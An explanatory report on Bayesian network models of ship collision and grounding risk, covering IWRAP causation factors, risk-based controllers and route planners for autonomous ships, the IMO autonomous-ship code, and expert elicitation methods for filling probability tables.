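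Friis-Hansen's document, last revised in 2008, lists default factors of 0.00005 for head-on collisions, 0.00011 for overtaking, and 0.00013 for crossings, merging routes and bends. The document recommends BNs, but these defaults come mainly from Fujii and Mizuki's observations. A user can therefore run IWRAP without a BN, or build one to justify a different factor for local conditions.

Estimating the risk of grounding takes an extra step, because an officer who misses a turn may still notice the mistake before the ship reaches the shore. IWRAP assumes that the officer checks the position at random moments, on average every 180 seconds. The probability that the officer does not check before the ship has sailed a distance d is exp(−d / a), where a is the distance the ship sails in 180 seconds.

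In an illustrative case, a shoal lies squarely across the route, three kilometres beyond a bend. At 7.5 metres per second, the average distance between position checks (*a*) is 1,350 metres, so the probability that a ship makes no check before reaching the shoal is 0.108. With 5,000 ships a year and the default grounding factor of 0.00016, the estimate is 5,000 × 0.00016 × 0.108 = 0.087 groundings a year, or one in about 12 years. If the shoal were half as far away, the estimate would be about three times as high. Porthin (2010) points out in *Interpretation of causation factors in IWRAP* that the model assumes every ship that notices the missed turn in time can avoid the ground. A large ship with little room to turn may not be able to.

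Porthin also found that IWRAP overestimates collisions at bends where opposing traffic keeps to separate lanes, because it ignores the distance between the lanes. A reply on the same page advises users to adjust the causation factor for the bend. That may correct the total, but the factor then reflects an error in counting collision candidates as well as what happens on the ship's bridge.

A separate model covers ships that lose engine power and drift aground, based on blackout rates, wind and repair times. In the 2008 version, the repair times averaged about an hour and came from discussions with two experienced ship's engineers rather than from recorded repairs.

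### Which conditions matter most?

Hänninen and Kujala (2012), in *Influences of variables on ship collision probability in a Bayesian belief network*, examined a network of human factors in ship collisions in the Gulf of Finland. They set each variable to each of its states in turn and recorded the change in the causation probability. They also used sensitivity analysis and mutual information, which measures how much learning the value of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Changing course during an encounter had the most influence on the causation probability.

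This ranking is plausible because a change of course is the last step before the ships pass or collide, so setting its state almost determines the outcome. In the illustrative network, the causation probability likewise rises 82-fold if one ship's manoeuvre is certain to fail, but only 11-fold if one officer is certain to be distracted. However, the ranking does not show a ship owner what to improve. Halving the rate of failed manoeuvres on all ships would lower the causation probability by only 8 per cent, while halving distraction would lower it by 45 per cent, because distraction is much more common.

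In *Towards an evidence-based probabilistic risk model for ship-grounding accidents*, Mazaheri, Montewka and Kujala (2016) tried to base the structure of a network on real events instead of expert opinion. They used 115 grounding reports from the Finnish and British authorities and 90 incident reports that Finnish pilots had to file. They drew a small causal graph for each accident, merged the graphs, and kept links that appeared in at least two accident reports or had statistical support. Their procedure resembles a framework that Montewka and colleagues proposed in 2014, in work on collisions involving passenger ferries.

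The network has 33 nodes, 49 links and 1,065 probabilities, and gives a grounding probability of 0.0000162. The following values show how much some of its variables can change this probability.

| Variable | Grounding probability in its best state | Grounding probability in its worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Ship off course | 0.000005 | 0.000107 |
| Loss of control | 0.000015 | 0.000114 |
| Complexity of the waterway | 0.000013 | 0.000038 |
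| Pilot on board | 0.000013 | 0.000024 |

Mazaheri and colleagues concluded that measures should concentrate on ships going off course, complex waterways and encounters with other traffic. They were less sure about the benefit of pilots, which they thought needed more study. To help users judge such results, they coloured each node, link and probability table by the strength of the evidence behind it.

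They also compared their grounding probability with those of two earlier networks, which gave 0.0000104 and 0.0000337, and took the similarity as support. But the reports were a better source for the new network's structure than for its probabilities. For 17 of the 33 variables, Mazaheri and colleagues took the probabilities entirely from those same two networks, which relied on expert judgement, so some agreement was likely whether or not the experts were right.

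*A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis*, by Trucco, Cagno and colleagues (2008), looked beyond the crew to the organisations behind it. They started from a fault tree for a high-speed craft colliding in open sea, with 38 human errors and 26 technical failures as basic events. They then built a BN of the ship's operator, the shipyard, the port, the regulators and the environment, and used it to adjust the probability of each basic event. Six experts supplied the judgements for the network.

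The team thought experts would find it easier to judge which working conditions accompany an error than to estimate the error's probability directly. The experts therefore started from an error that had already happened, and the team used Bayes' rule to convert their answers into the probability of an error under given working conditions.

When a helmsman had made an error, the estimated chance that the crew knew their job well, the ship's position was correct and the satellite navigation worked was 5 per cent. The estimated chance that all three were bad was 25 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that the overall error probability is 0.001, and that good conditions prevail 60 per cent of the time and bad ones 1 per cent. The error probability is then 0.05 × 0.001 / 0.60, or 0.00008, in good conditions and 0.25 × 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.025, in bad ones. If bad conditions were twice as common,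 the second figure would halve, so the result depends as much on how often the conditions occur as on what the experts know about errors.

Trucco and colleagues found that crew characteristics affected the collision probability far more than the quality of international shipping rules or compliance with them. The difference was greater in a North Sea scenario with bad weather than in a calm, crowded Mediterranean one. This finding supports spending on crew selection and training, though it is based on six experts' beliefs rather than a comparison of accident rates.

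Their treatment of shared causes is also questionable. They state that the method needs no extra calculation to account for organisational factors that affect several basic events. But their scenarios left those factors uncertain, and averaging each error probability over them separately would make joint failures appear too rare, as in the flange example.

### Can the two factors be estimated separately?

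Multiplying the number of candidates by an average causation probability gives the right answer only if the number of candidates and the causation probability are unrelated. In the illustrative crossing, visibility is poor 3 per cent of the time. If fog tends to form during the morning rush, 10 per cent of the candidates might occur in poor visibility. The causation probability averaged over candidates would then be 0.0002 instead of 0.00013, and the estimate would rise from 0.052 to 0.08 collisions a year. An analyst can correct this by counting candidates separately for good and poor visibility.

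A related problem, which is harder to correct, is that AIS records show where ships went after their officers had reacted to other traffic. If an officer alters course slightly several miles before a meeting, the ships' tracks never point at each other and the pair may not be counted as a collision candidate. The "blind" traffic in the formula therefore already reflects some successful avoidance, and multiplying by a causation probability counts part of that avoidance twice.

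*Integration of individual encounter information into causation probability modelling of ship collision* (2019) feeds data about each encounter into a causation network and then combines the results, instead of applying one average to all encounters. The network is "credal", meaning it uses ranges of probabilities rather than single values. Zhang (2017), in *Predictive Risk Modelling with Bayesian Network for Maritime Applications*, also used ranges for collision causation and found that judgements from different experts led to different results. Encounter data can reduce uncertainty about traffic, but they do not resolve disagreements about how officers behave.

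Analysts without a causation network often use a factor estimated for other waters. Friis-Hansen's compilation shows when this is risky. The values below are failures per 10,000 candidates.

| Waters | Head-on | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Dover Strait, no traffic separation | 5.18 | 1.11 |
| Dover Strait, with traffic separation | 3.15 | 0.95 |
| Japanese straits | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| Øresund, between Denmark and Sweden | 0.27 | not given |

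The crossing values differ by less than a third, but the highest head-on value is 19 times the lowest. This is probably partly because the number of head-on candidates, unlike the number of crossing candidates, depends on the assumed spread of traffic. MacDuff's Dover values are valid only if ships are assumed to be scattered at random across the channel. An analyst who combines them with a narrower spread taken from AIS will get the wrong frequency, even for the Dover Strait.

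Causation factors also depend on local conditions. The default factors describe well-regulated traffic in Japan, and Friis-Hansen advised higher values for Nordic waters because of their visibility, darkness, currents and wind. According to IALA's *Causation Probabilities from Literature*, Fujii and Mizuki suggested doubling their factors where visibility is below one kilometre for 3 to 10 per cent of the time, and multiplying them by eight where it is that poor for 10 to 30 per cent. IALA's *Factors Influencing Causation Probability* cites an estimate that shore-based traffic control can cut the causation probability for ships striking bridges by a factor of two to three. Analysts usually calibrate the factor to local accident records, but these contain very little data for a crossing with one collision in 19 years.

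Accident reports also leave out the encounters in which ships pass safely. In the illustrative network, officers are distracted 5 per cent of the time overall, but on 54 per cent of the ships that collide. An analyst who has only collision reports can estimate the 54 per cent but not the 5 per cent, and needs both to work out how much distraction adds to the risk.

*Bayesian Network Model and Causal Analysis of Ship Collisions in Zhejiang Coastal Waters* used 60 collisions to build a network with 19 causal nodes and another 10 to test it. Such a network can show which causes tend to occur together in collisions, but its data contain no encounters that ended safely. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks* also starts from accident reports, in this case from the Dover Strait between 2004 and 2020, and adds expert judgement where the reports are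 not enough.

Mazaheri and colleagues partly remedy this by using pilots' incident reports, which describe ships that got into difficulty and escaped, but uneventful voyages are still missing. The grounding probabilities in their network imply that a ship is off course about 11 per cent of the time. They estimated the probabilities for that variable from accident and incident reports, so the figure may be too high for ordinary traffic.

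Zhang avoided the problem in a separate study of injuries to seafarers by surveying crew members about their ordinary work as well as their accidents. For collisions, AIS data can supply many of the missing safe encounters, including how close the ships came and when they turned. AIS does not record whether the officer was tired or distracted, so researchers would need to observe officers on the bridge to learn how often this happens when nothing goes wrong.

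## How does an autonomous ship use a Bayesian network while under way?

The collision networks described so far model officers on a bridge, and analysts use them ashore to estimate accident rates. An autonomous ship may have nobody on the bridge, and its software has to decide what to do in the next few minutes. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 2018 review of 64 collision and grounding models found none directly suitable for such ships. It proposes an online risk model, a BN that the ship updates from sensor and operating data during the voyage.

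### From unsafe commands to a network

The Finnish and British accident reports supplied the structure of a network for groundings, but autonomous ships have too few recorded accidents for this approach. Utne and colleagues therefore started from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method proposed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures. This suits software, which can issue a dangerous command even when every component works as designed. Software can also connect machinery that engineers had kept physically separate for redundancy.

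The analyst first describes the ship as a hierarchy of controllers and lists the information each one needs. In the team's example, a person on shore plans and supervises the voyage, a guidance system adjusts the route, and lower-level controls run the engines and steering. The example focuses on the guidance system, which needs information such as the ship's own position and the positions and intentions of nearby vessels.

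Next, the analyst states the hazard and the constraint that prevents it. Here the hazard is coming too close to an obstacle, and the constraint is that a zone around the ship must stay clear. The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands or missing commands that could break the constraint. The team found four for a route update: the new route leads too close to an obstacle, the new route is safe but the ship does not follow it, a needed update never comes, or it comes too late.

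In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The team described seven scenarios for the first unsafe action. In one of them, the software misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way. Poor visibility and unreliable classification software make this scenario more likely.

These results give the BN its structure. The hazard becomes the final node and the unsafe action becomes its parent. The scenarios form the next layer, and their causes are mostly root nodes. Traffic density contributes to three scenarios, so it has an arrow to each. Some scenarios also affect others. Misclassifying an iceberg matters because it leads to a wrong prediction of its movements, so the arrow runs from classification to prediction. The analyst then fills in the CPTs and decides which nodes the ship can update from its sensors, and how often.

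Utne and colleagues left the CPTs empty, and filling them would take a lot of work. The node for predicting an obstacle's intentions has six causes and two other scenarios as parents, so with the states they suggest, its CPT would need 8,748 rows. A complete model would also need a network for each of the other unsafe actions, and STPA has no agreed way to decide which ones to model in the most detail. Nevertheless, *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* found that STPA and BNs were the most common risk assessment tools in risk-based design.

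### Choosing between two speeds

Johansen and Utne connected a Bayesian network to a ship's controls in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022). Their supervisory risk controller can change which machinery is running, the control mode and the target speed. Sensor and operating data set the states of nodes in the network, which returns a measure of risk that the controller weighs against operating cost. Johansen argues in a doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), that existing control systems optimise efficiency and cost well but often cannot assess safety.

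One simple way to combine the two is to express risk as an expected loss in money:

total cost of a choice = operating cost + P(accident | choice, sensor data) × loss from the accident

Suppose a ship has to cover 12 nautical miles of a busy strait at either 12 or 8 knots. All the numbers are illustrative. The fast passage costs €1,000 and the slow one €1,300, because the delay costs more than the fuel saved. The main danger is detecting another vessel too late, which leads to a collision with probability 0.01. A collision costs €5 million, so each 0.001 increase in the probability of late detection adds €50 to the expected loss.

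| | 12 knots | 8 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection, good visibility | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Late detection, poor visibility | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Total cost, good visibility | €1,100 | €1,350 |
| Total cost, poor visibility | €2,000 | €1,500 |

The ship should therefore keep to 12 knots in good visibility and slow down in poor visibility. But its visibility sensor may be wrong. If visibility is poor 10 per cent of the time and the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time in either condition, a reading of "poor" raises the probability of poor visibility from 0.10 to 0.50. The total cost is then €1,550 at 12 knots and €1,425 at 8 knots, so the controller slows the ship, as it would whenever the probability of poor visibility was above one-third.

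A rule that slows the ship whenever the sensor reads "poor" could produce the same behaviour. As with the offshore leak models, the BN becomes useful when many uncertain conditions act together, such as traffic, weather and engine condition.

Utne and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the risk of each choice. In the first, the BN estimates the present risk, and a separate model predicts how each command would change it. In the second, the ship simulates the next part of the voyage under each set of commands and runs the BN on the results.

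### Tests of the controller

Johansen and Utne tested their controller in a case study of a route with changing conditions and reported that it chose the optimum machinery, control mode and speed. "Optimum" depends on the controller's own estimates of risk and cost, so the result shows that the decision procedure works but gives little evidence of whether the estimates are right.

Comparing the controller's decisions with those of a human crew is a more independent check. Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, added electronic charts to the controller and compared its behaviour with data from an existing crewed ship on two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. This suggests that its choices are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but the comparison is weaker evidence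 than a voyage with the controller in command, and two routes are far too few to show how often the controller would cause or prevent an accident.

In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of risk: expected economic loss, individual risk (the risk to a particular person) and the probability of a hazardous event. They used simulations and field trials in Norway's Trondheimsfjord, where an autonomous surface vessel followed an underwater one. The choice of measure affected the vessel's planned path.

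The best route can depend on which measure of risk the ship uses. In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed ship can take a route close to rocks, where it runs aground with probability 0.0004 at a cost of €500,000, or a route through traffic, where it collides with probability 0.0001 at a cost of €5 million. The traffic route minimises the probability of an accident. The rocky route minimises expected loss, which is €200 there and €500 in traffic. The rocky route also has the lower individual risk, because grounding an uncrewed ship would endanger nobody, whereas a collision could kill someone on another vessel. The BN can supply all these probabilities, but somebody has to decide which measure the ship should use.

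Researchers have also used a BN to decide what people on shore should monitor. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) studied an autonomous passenger ferry in trial operation. The most important indicators of losing navigational control were strong wind, battery health, and delayed or lost data. The study recommends showing these indicators to operators in the shore control centre to help them decide when to take over.

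### Planning a route around risk

Two simulation studies from 2026 put a BN inside the program that plans the ship's route. Both planners use a method called RRT*, which picks random points on the chart and connects each to nearby points it has already reached, gradually building a tree of possible routes. Whenever a new point offers a better way to reach an old one, the planner changes the connection. Ordinary RRT* looks for the shortest route, while these versions also account for risk.

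Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, simulated a vessel among fixed and moving obstacles. Their planner minimises

α × length + (1 − α) × β × risk

where α is the weight on length and β puts the two terms on a comparable scale. The BN estimates the probability of collision or grounding from five inputs, including water depth and how close another ship will pass. The team ran 50 trials for each value of α.

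| Weight on length (α) | Mean path length | Mean accident probability from the BN | Highest probability in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.094 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.3 cut the mean estimated accident probability by 73 per cent and made the path only 8 per cent longer. But the planner relies on random points, and at least one trial with α at 0.3 still produced a path with a probability of 0.50. A ship sails only one of these paths, so the worst trials matter as well as the average.

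The baseline was the same planner set to find the shortest path, which gave the highest accident probabilities. This comparison is weak because the same BN was used to steer the planner away from danger and to score the results. If the BN underestimates some danger, the planner will steer towards it and still score well. The mean of exactly zero at α = 0.1 also shows that these figures are not realistic accident probabilities. The abstract claims improvements over navigation that relies only on laser ranging or cameras, but the reported trials compare only different settings of this planner.

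Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, simulated a ship entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. They used the dimensions of a real research vessel, 36 metres long, but did not model how it moves. For each point on a possible path, the BN estimates how severe a collision or grounding there would be, given the ship's heading and time of arrival. The planner gives each level of severity a weight, from 0 for negligible to 256 for catastrophic, and turns the result into a risk index:

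index for one type of accident = sum of P(severity) × weight / 256

It then combines the indexes for collision and grounding into a single index between 0 and 1, and rejects any path on which this index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point. With the published settings, and ignoring turns, each metre of path adds a penalty of 0.1 plus 90 times the index. The penalty for a metre with an index of 0.01 is therefore ten times that for a metre with no risk, so the planner would accept a risk-free detour up to ten times as long.

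Gezer and colleagues set the BN's weights themselves and did not calibrate them to accident data, so they warn against reading the limit of 0.15 literally, as allowing a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident at a single point. The values are only useful for comparing one place or manoeuvre with another. That may be enough to find the less dangerous of two equally long paths, but deciding how much extra fuel a safer path is worth, or what level of risk is acceptable, requires roughly accurate probabilities.

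The study's firmest result is its computing time of about 0.19 milliseconds per risk calculation. The ship sails at 3 metres per second, and the team required a new plan every 50 metres, or every 16.7 seconds, which leaves time for about 88,000 calculations. Each new point has more neighbours as the tree fills up, so the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points. The planner could therefore use about 1,640 points before running out of time. At twice the speed, the limit would be about 1,160. With a BN that took ten times as long to calculate, it would be about 520, so a more detailed BN leaves the planner with fewer routes to compare.

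The planner stores the BN's full results at every point, so an operator can see whether grounding or collision makes an area dangerous. But it assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed, and if there are several, it considers only the one that will pass closest. It ignores the international rules for avoiding collisions, so it may pass another ship on the side they forbid. Gezer and colleagues point out that a manoeuvre other crews do not expect adds risk even when the ships are far apart. They did not compare their planner with any other.

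### What if the sensors are wrong?

The BN risk model is meant to guard against bad decisions by the guidance system, but both often depend on the same sensors. If a satellite receiver reports a position 200 metres from the ship's true one, the guidance system may steer the ship towards a shoal. The BN then uses the depth at the same false position, where the water is deep.

Suppose, for illustration, that the guidance system steers towards a shoal on one passage in 1,000, and that the risk model misses 5 per cent of these errors. If the two fail independently, the probability of an undetected error on a passage is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. If half the guidance errors come from a false position that also makes the risk model miss them, and the model misses 5 per cent of the rest, the probability is 0.0005 + 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000525, more than ten times as high. This is the same kind of common-cause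 failure as the miscalibrated level sensors.

The network can include sensor reliability as a node, as in the design by Utne and colleagues. A fixed value based on equipment quality would not change when a receiver failed. Utne and colleagues suggest that a more refined model could monitor noise, stray readings and the loss of satellite signals, and warn the guidance system that the ship's position is uncertain. This monitoring would miss a receiver that gives a steady but false position, so the ship also needs a separate source, such as radar measurements of the coastline or echo soundings compared with the chart.

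### Verifying a controller with unproven probabilities

Errors in the CPTs are harder to notice than a failed sensor, because the ship behaves just as its designers intended. In the example with two speeds, suppose the true probability that a late detection leads to a collision is 0.003, not the 0.01 in the CPT. The total cost in poor visibility would then be €1,300 at 12 knots and €1,360 at 8 knots, so the controller should not slow down even when it is certain of fog. If the CPT instead set the probability too low, the controller would sail too fast. The CPTs for autonomous ships come largely from expert judgement, and the designers have few accidents to check them against.

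Johansen and colleagues verified their controller against safety and performance requirements with a formal method based on temporal logic and Gaussian processes. Temporal logic expresses requirements over time, such as "the ship always stays at least 100 metres from an obstacle", in a form that a computer can check. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses results from tested conditions to estimate the results in untested ones and how uncertain those estimates are.

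A check on distance does not depend on the BN's probabilities, so it can provide evidence of safety even if they are wrong. But it cannot show that the controller balances risk and cost correctly, and it covers only the conditions and requirements the designers included. A cautious design would therefore enforce minimum distances separately and let the BN choose only among actions that satisfy them. Gezer and colleagues describe control methods that enforce such limits over short periods, but these methods do not account for how likely or severe an accident would be.

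In a related approach, *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) turns the results of a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem for the ship to solve. The approach still includes human supervisors, for example in remote control centres.

### The international code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships, so it doesn't cover passenger ferries like the one in the 2022 study. It covers both remotely controlled and autonomous ships, and aims for the safety expected of a conventional ship. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

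The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes it as "goal-based", meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves designers some freedom in how to achieve it. The code puts strong emphasis on risk assessment, and a designer could use an online BN as part of the case that a ship is safe enough.

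Making that case will be difficult. Gezer and colleagues cite figures from investigators, who found that human actions contributed to 54.2 per cent of the marine accidents and incidents they examined in Europe between 2015 and 2024. Ships without crews might avoid some of these accidents and incidents, but they have nobody on board to fight a fire or contain a leak. A model that covers only collision and grounding does not account for this disadvantage.

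As of October 2026, IMO plans to re-establish a working group at a meeting in December to design an "experience-building phase" for the voluntary code. IMO intends to use the results to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

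## Where do the probabilities come from when data are scarce?

Analysts have to fill in the CPTs for the collision networks, the offshore leak models and the controllers of autonomous ships. Plants keep failure records for valves and sensors, but few companies record how often tired technicians miss faults. For nodes without such data, analysts usually ask experts, but they soon have too many questions to ask.

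Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the number of probabilities that a node requires:

number = (s1 × s2 × ... × sn) × (s − 1)

Here s1 to sn are the numbers of states of the parents, and s is the number of states of the node itself. A two-state node with ten two-state parents needs 2^10 × 1 = 1,024 probabilities. At two minutes per probability, an expert would spend 34 hours on one node.

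Accident records seldom contain enough cases to supply the missing probabilities. If each of ten conditions is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all ten occur together in one case out of ten billion. Zhang describes a maritime network with 46 variables whose probabilities came from only 93 accidents.

One way to shorten the tables is to add summary nodes to the graph. Suppose five of the ten parents describe the crew and five the equipment. If each group leads to a two-state summary node, and the two summary nodes lead to the original node, the three tables need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 probabilities. The original node then depends only on the overall condition of the crew and of the equipment, so the analyst can no longer model interactions between individual parents from different groups, such as the special danger of a new crew member using an old radar.

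### Eleven numbers instead of 1,024

The noisy-OR rule, which the domino models used to combine heat and blast, reduces the number further. Each cause has a strength p, the probability that it produces the effect by itself. A leak term covers all the causes that the model leaves out:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ...

The product includes only the causes that are present. Ten causes need ten strengths and a leak term, or 11 numbers.

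Suppose that three conditions can make an operator miss an alarm. In this illustrative case, fatigue has a strength of 0.20, noise 0.10 and a poor display 0.05, and the leak is 0.01. With all three present, the probability of a missed alarm is

1 − 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.32

The wording of the question matters because an expert who says that tired operators miss 20 per cent of alarms is probably including alarms they would have missed anyway. With a leak of 0.01 the difference is negligible, but with a leak of 0.15 the strength of fatigue would be only 1 − 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.06, rather than 0.20.

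Noisy-OR allows causes to occur together, however often, but it assumes that each one acts through its own mechanism, so that the presence of one does not change the strength of another. Redundant barriers violate this assumption. When the level in the petrol tank is too high, the tank overflows only if both the operator and the automatic shutdown fail. The analyst needs an AND gate here, because each failure alone has a strength of 0 and noisy-OR would therefore give an overflow probability of 0 when both occur, although an overflow is then certain.

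Working conditions can violate the independence assumption less obviously. A tired operator may cope with one alarm and a rested operator with twenty, but a tired operator facing twenty misses most of them. For such cases, Drury and colleagues describe an extension in which the analyst groups parents that interact, gives each group its own table, and assumes independence only between groups. Ten parents in five pairs would need 5 × 4 = 20 probabilities, far fewer than the 1,024 in a full table. How often the plain rule is good enough depends on the network. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, cite a study of three existing networks in which noisy-MAX, the version for nodes with more than two states, fitted up to half of the tables well in two of them.

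The leak term in a noisy-OR gate needs to be estimated as carefully as the link strengths. In *Failure Modeling and Analysis of Offshore Process Components*, Deyab (2017) estimated a subsea pipeline's probability of failure from 21 basic events, using three rules. Ordinary OR gates gave 0.0143, noisy-OR gave 0.00375, and noisy-OR with a leak gave 0.0512, almost 14 times the figure without one.

In one of Deyab's smaller examples, auxiliary equipment fails because of long use (probability 0.0003, strength 0.7) or a design fault (probability 0.00001, strength 0.2). Together these causes give a failure probability of about 0.0002. Adding a leak of 0.01 raises it to 0.0102, so unnamed causes account for 98 per cent of the result. (The thesis gives 0.102, because one table has 10 where it should have 0.99999.) The leak dominates, although it is much smaller than either strength, because it always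 applies and the named causes are rarely present.

### Filling a table from a few answers

Many human and organisational conditions are graded, for example from "very low" to "very high". The ranked nodes method places these grades on a scale from 0 to 1. With five grades, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2 and "very high" covers 0.8 to 1. Experts weight each parent, and the analyst chooses how to combine the parents and how widely to spread the result.

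Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the quality of a ship's lookout depends on rest and training, and that rest has three times the weight of training. If rest is "low" (0.3 at its midpoint) and training is "high" (0.7), the weighted average is (3 × 0.3 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.4. A normal curve centred on 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives probabilities of 0.48 each for a "low" and a "medium" lookout, and 0.02 each for "very low" and "high". Repeating this for all 25 combinations of rest and training uses only the two weights and the standard deviation to fill a table that would otherwise need 100 answers.

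With an average, good training can make up for lack of sleep. If the experts think it cannot, the analyst can use a weighted minimum instead, which keeps the result close to the value of the worst parent.

Interpolation fills in a probability table from a few rows that experts have estimated. Zhang describes a ship collision model in which Martins and Maturana started with the probabilities for all conditions being good and all being bad, then filled in the values between them in equal steps. Suppose an officer fails to notice another ship with probability 0.001 if four conditions are good and 0.40 if all four are bad. With equal steps, one bad condition gives 0.001 + 0.399 / 4, or about 0.10. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale would give 0.0045. The analyst's choice of scale changes the probability by a factor of 22, even though the experts' answers are the same.

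The success likelihood index method (SLIM) is an older technique for estimating the probability of human error. Experts weight and rate each condition that affects a task, and the analyst multiplies each weight by its rating and adds the results to get an index. The analyst then uses two tasks with known error probabilities to fit a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the error probability. This line converts the index for any other task into a probability.

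The offshore leak models also use weights, but they multiply a base probability by a weighted sum of multipliers for the risk influencing factors. Three factors with six grades each have 216 combinations, and the analyst can calculate the probabilities for all of them from one base probability, three weights and the standard multipliers. This method assumes that the factors' effects are additive. For example, if time pressure has a weight of 0.5, worsening it from grade c to grade e adds three times the base probability, however well the technician is trained.

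### How well do the shortcuts work?

In *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016) compared five ways of filling these tables for human reliability analysis, including ranked nodes, the method of Røed and colleagues, and functional interpolation, which fits a probability distribution to selected rows and interpolates between them. They tested the methods on two simple examples designed to bring out strong influences, interactions and uncertainty. The main weaknesses were in handling several factors that depended on one another, and relationships that differed in how uncertain they were.

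Functional interpolation was least affected by these problems, but experts have to supply a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of parents. Ten two-state parents require all 1,024 rows, so the method saves no work. With three states per parent, it would require 1,024 of the 59,049 rows.

Blomaard and colleagues used a firmer standard of comparison, 34 tables that experts had filled in completely for studies of bees, food security and polar bears. The largest table, on sea ice, had 288 probabilities. The team tried to reproduce the tables from fewer numbers and was most interested in InterBeta, which fits a beta distribution to the best and worst rows and interpolates between the two.

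| Method | Numbers needed | Rows with the same most likely state as the full table |
|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, with a weight for each parent | 11 | 76% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 61–71% |

These results are probably better than analysts could expect in practice. A computer optimized the weights and other settings to fit the full table as closely as possible, whereas a real panel would have to judge them without seeing that table. Agreement with the full table also shows only that a method can reproduce experts' opinions, which may be wrong.

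Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini (2020), in *A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability*, tested four Bayesian networks against 129 records of people evacuating an offshore installation in a virtual environment. Two networks used the fixed rules of established human-reliability methods, one learned its probability tables from the records alone, and a BN version of SLIM combined the records with a formula. The two networks that used the records generally did better than the two that relied on rules, which is unsurprising because only they could adapt to the data. The team also warns that it had to modify the original methods for the comparison.

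The combined model did better than learning from the records alone, especially when data were scarce. Six two-state variables have 64 combinations, so 129 records average about two per combination. A reasonable formula helps with the combinations that the records barely cover.

### What does a sound elicitation involve?

Every shortcut still needs some numbers from experts. Organisers of an elicitation should look for people who know the work first-hand, even if they have no training in statistics, and ask about things they could observe. For example, a ship's officer can give a better answer to "In 1,000 crossing encounters in fog, how often would the officer on watch not notice the other ship until it was a mile away?" than to "How likely is poor detection?", which is too vague.

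The organisers first brief the experts on the model, warn them about common biases such as overconfidence, and give them practice questions. They then ask the experts for best estimates and ranges, and for the reasons behind both.

Established procedures differ in how the experts exchange views. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator guides a discussion towards consensus. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them in private, and the organisers then combine the revised estimates mathematically. Private estimates are particularly valuable on a ship or a drilling rig, where a junior officer may hesitate to contradict a captain.

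Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests experts with questions whose answers the analyst knows but they do not, such as the number of engine blackouts that ships reported in a certain port last year. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance that the truth lies below them. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 90 per cent of the true answers will fall between the low and high values. A calibration score measures how well the answers fit this pattern, and an information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration may get a weight of zero.

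Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The true answer lies within expert A's range nine times and within expert B's range only four times, with B's misses evenly divided between too high and too low. A's calibration score is about 0.68 and B's is about 0.002. Even if B's narrower ranges give B three times A's information score, A gets 99 per cent of the weight. If A puts the probability of missing a ship at 0.001 and B puts it at 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.05 with equal weights and 0.0018 with Cooke's method.

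The weights should predict how well experts answer questions that were not used to set them. Researchers have checked this by holding back some test questions from past panels, and performance weights have done better than equal weights more often than they have done worse. Weighting cannot help much if the experts are equally good. In the study of bees that Blomaard and colleagues used, the calibration scores of ten experts did not differ significantly, and the analysts weighted them equally. Skill on test questions also may not carry over to estimating human error. A captain who estimates reported blackouts well may be no better than others at judging how often a tired officer overlooks a radar echo, and there is usually no true value to check their estimates against.

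### How have plant and marine researchers done it?

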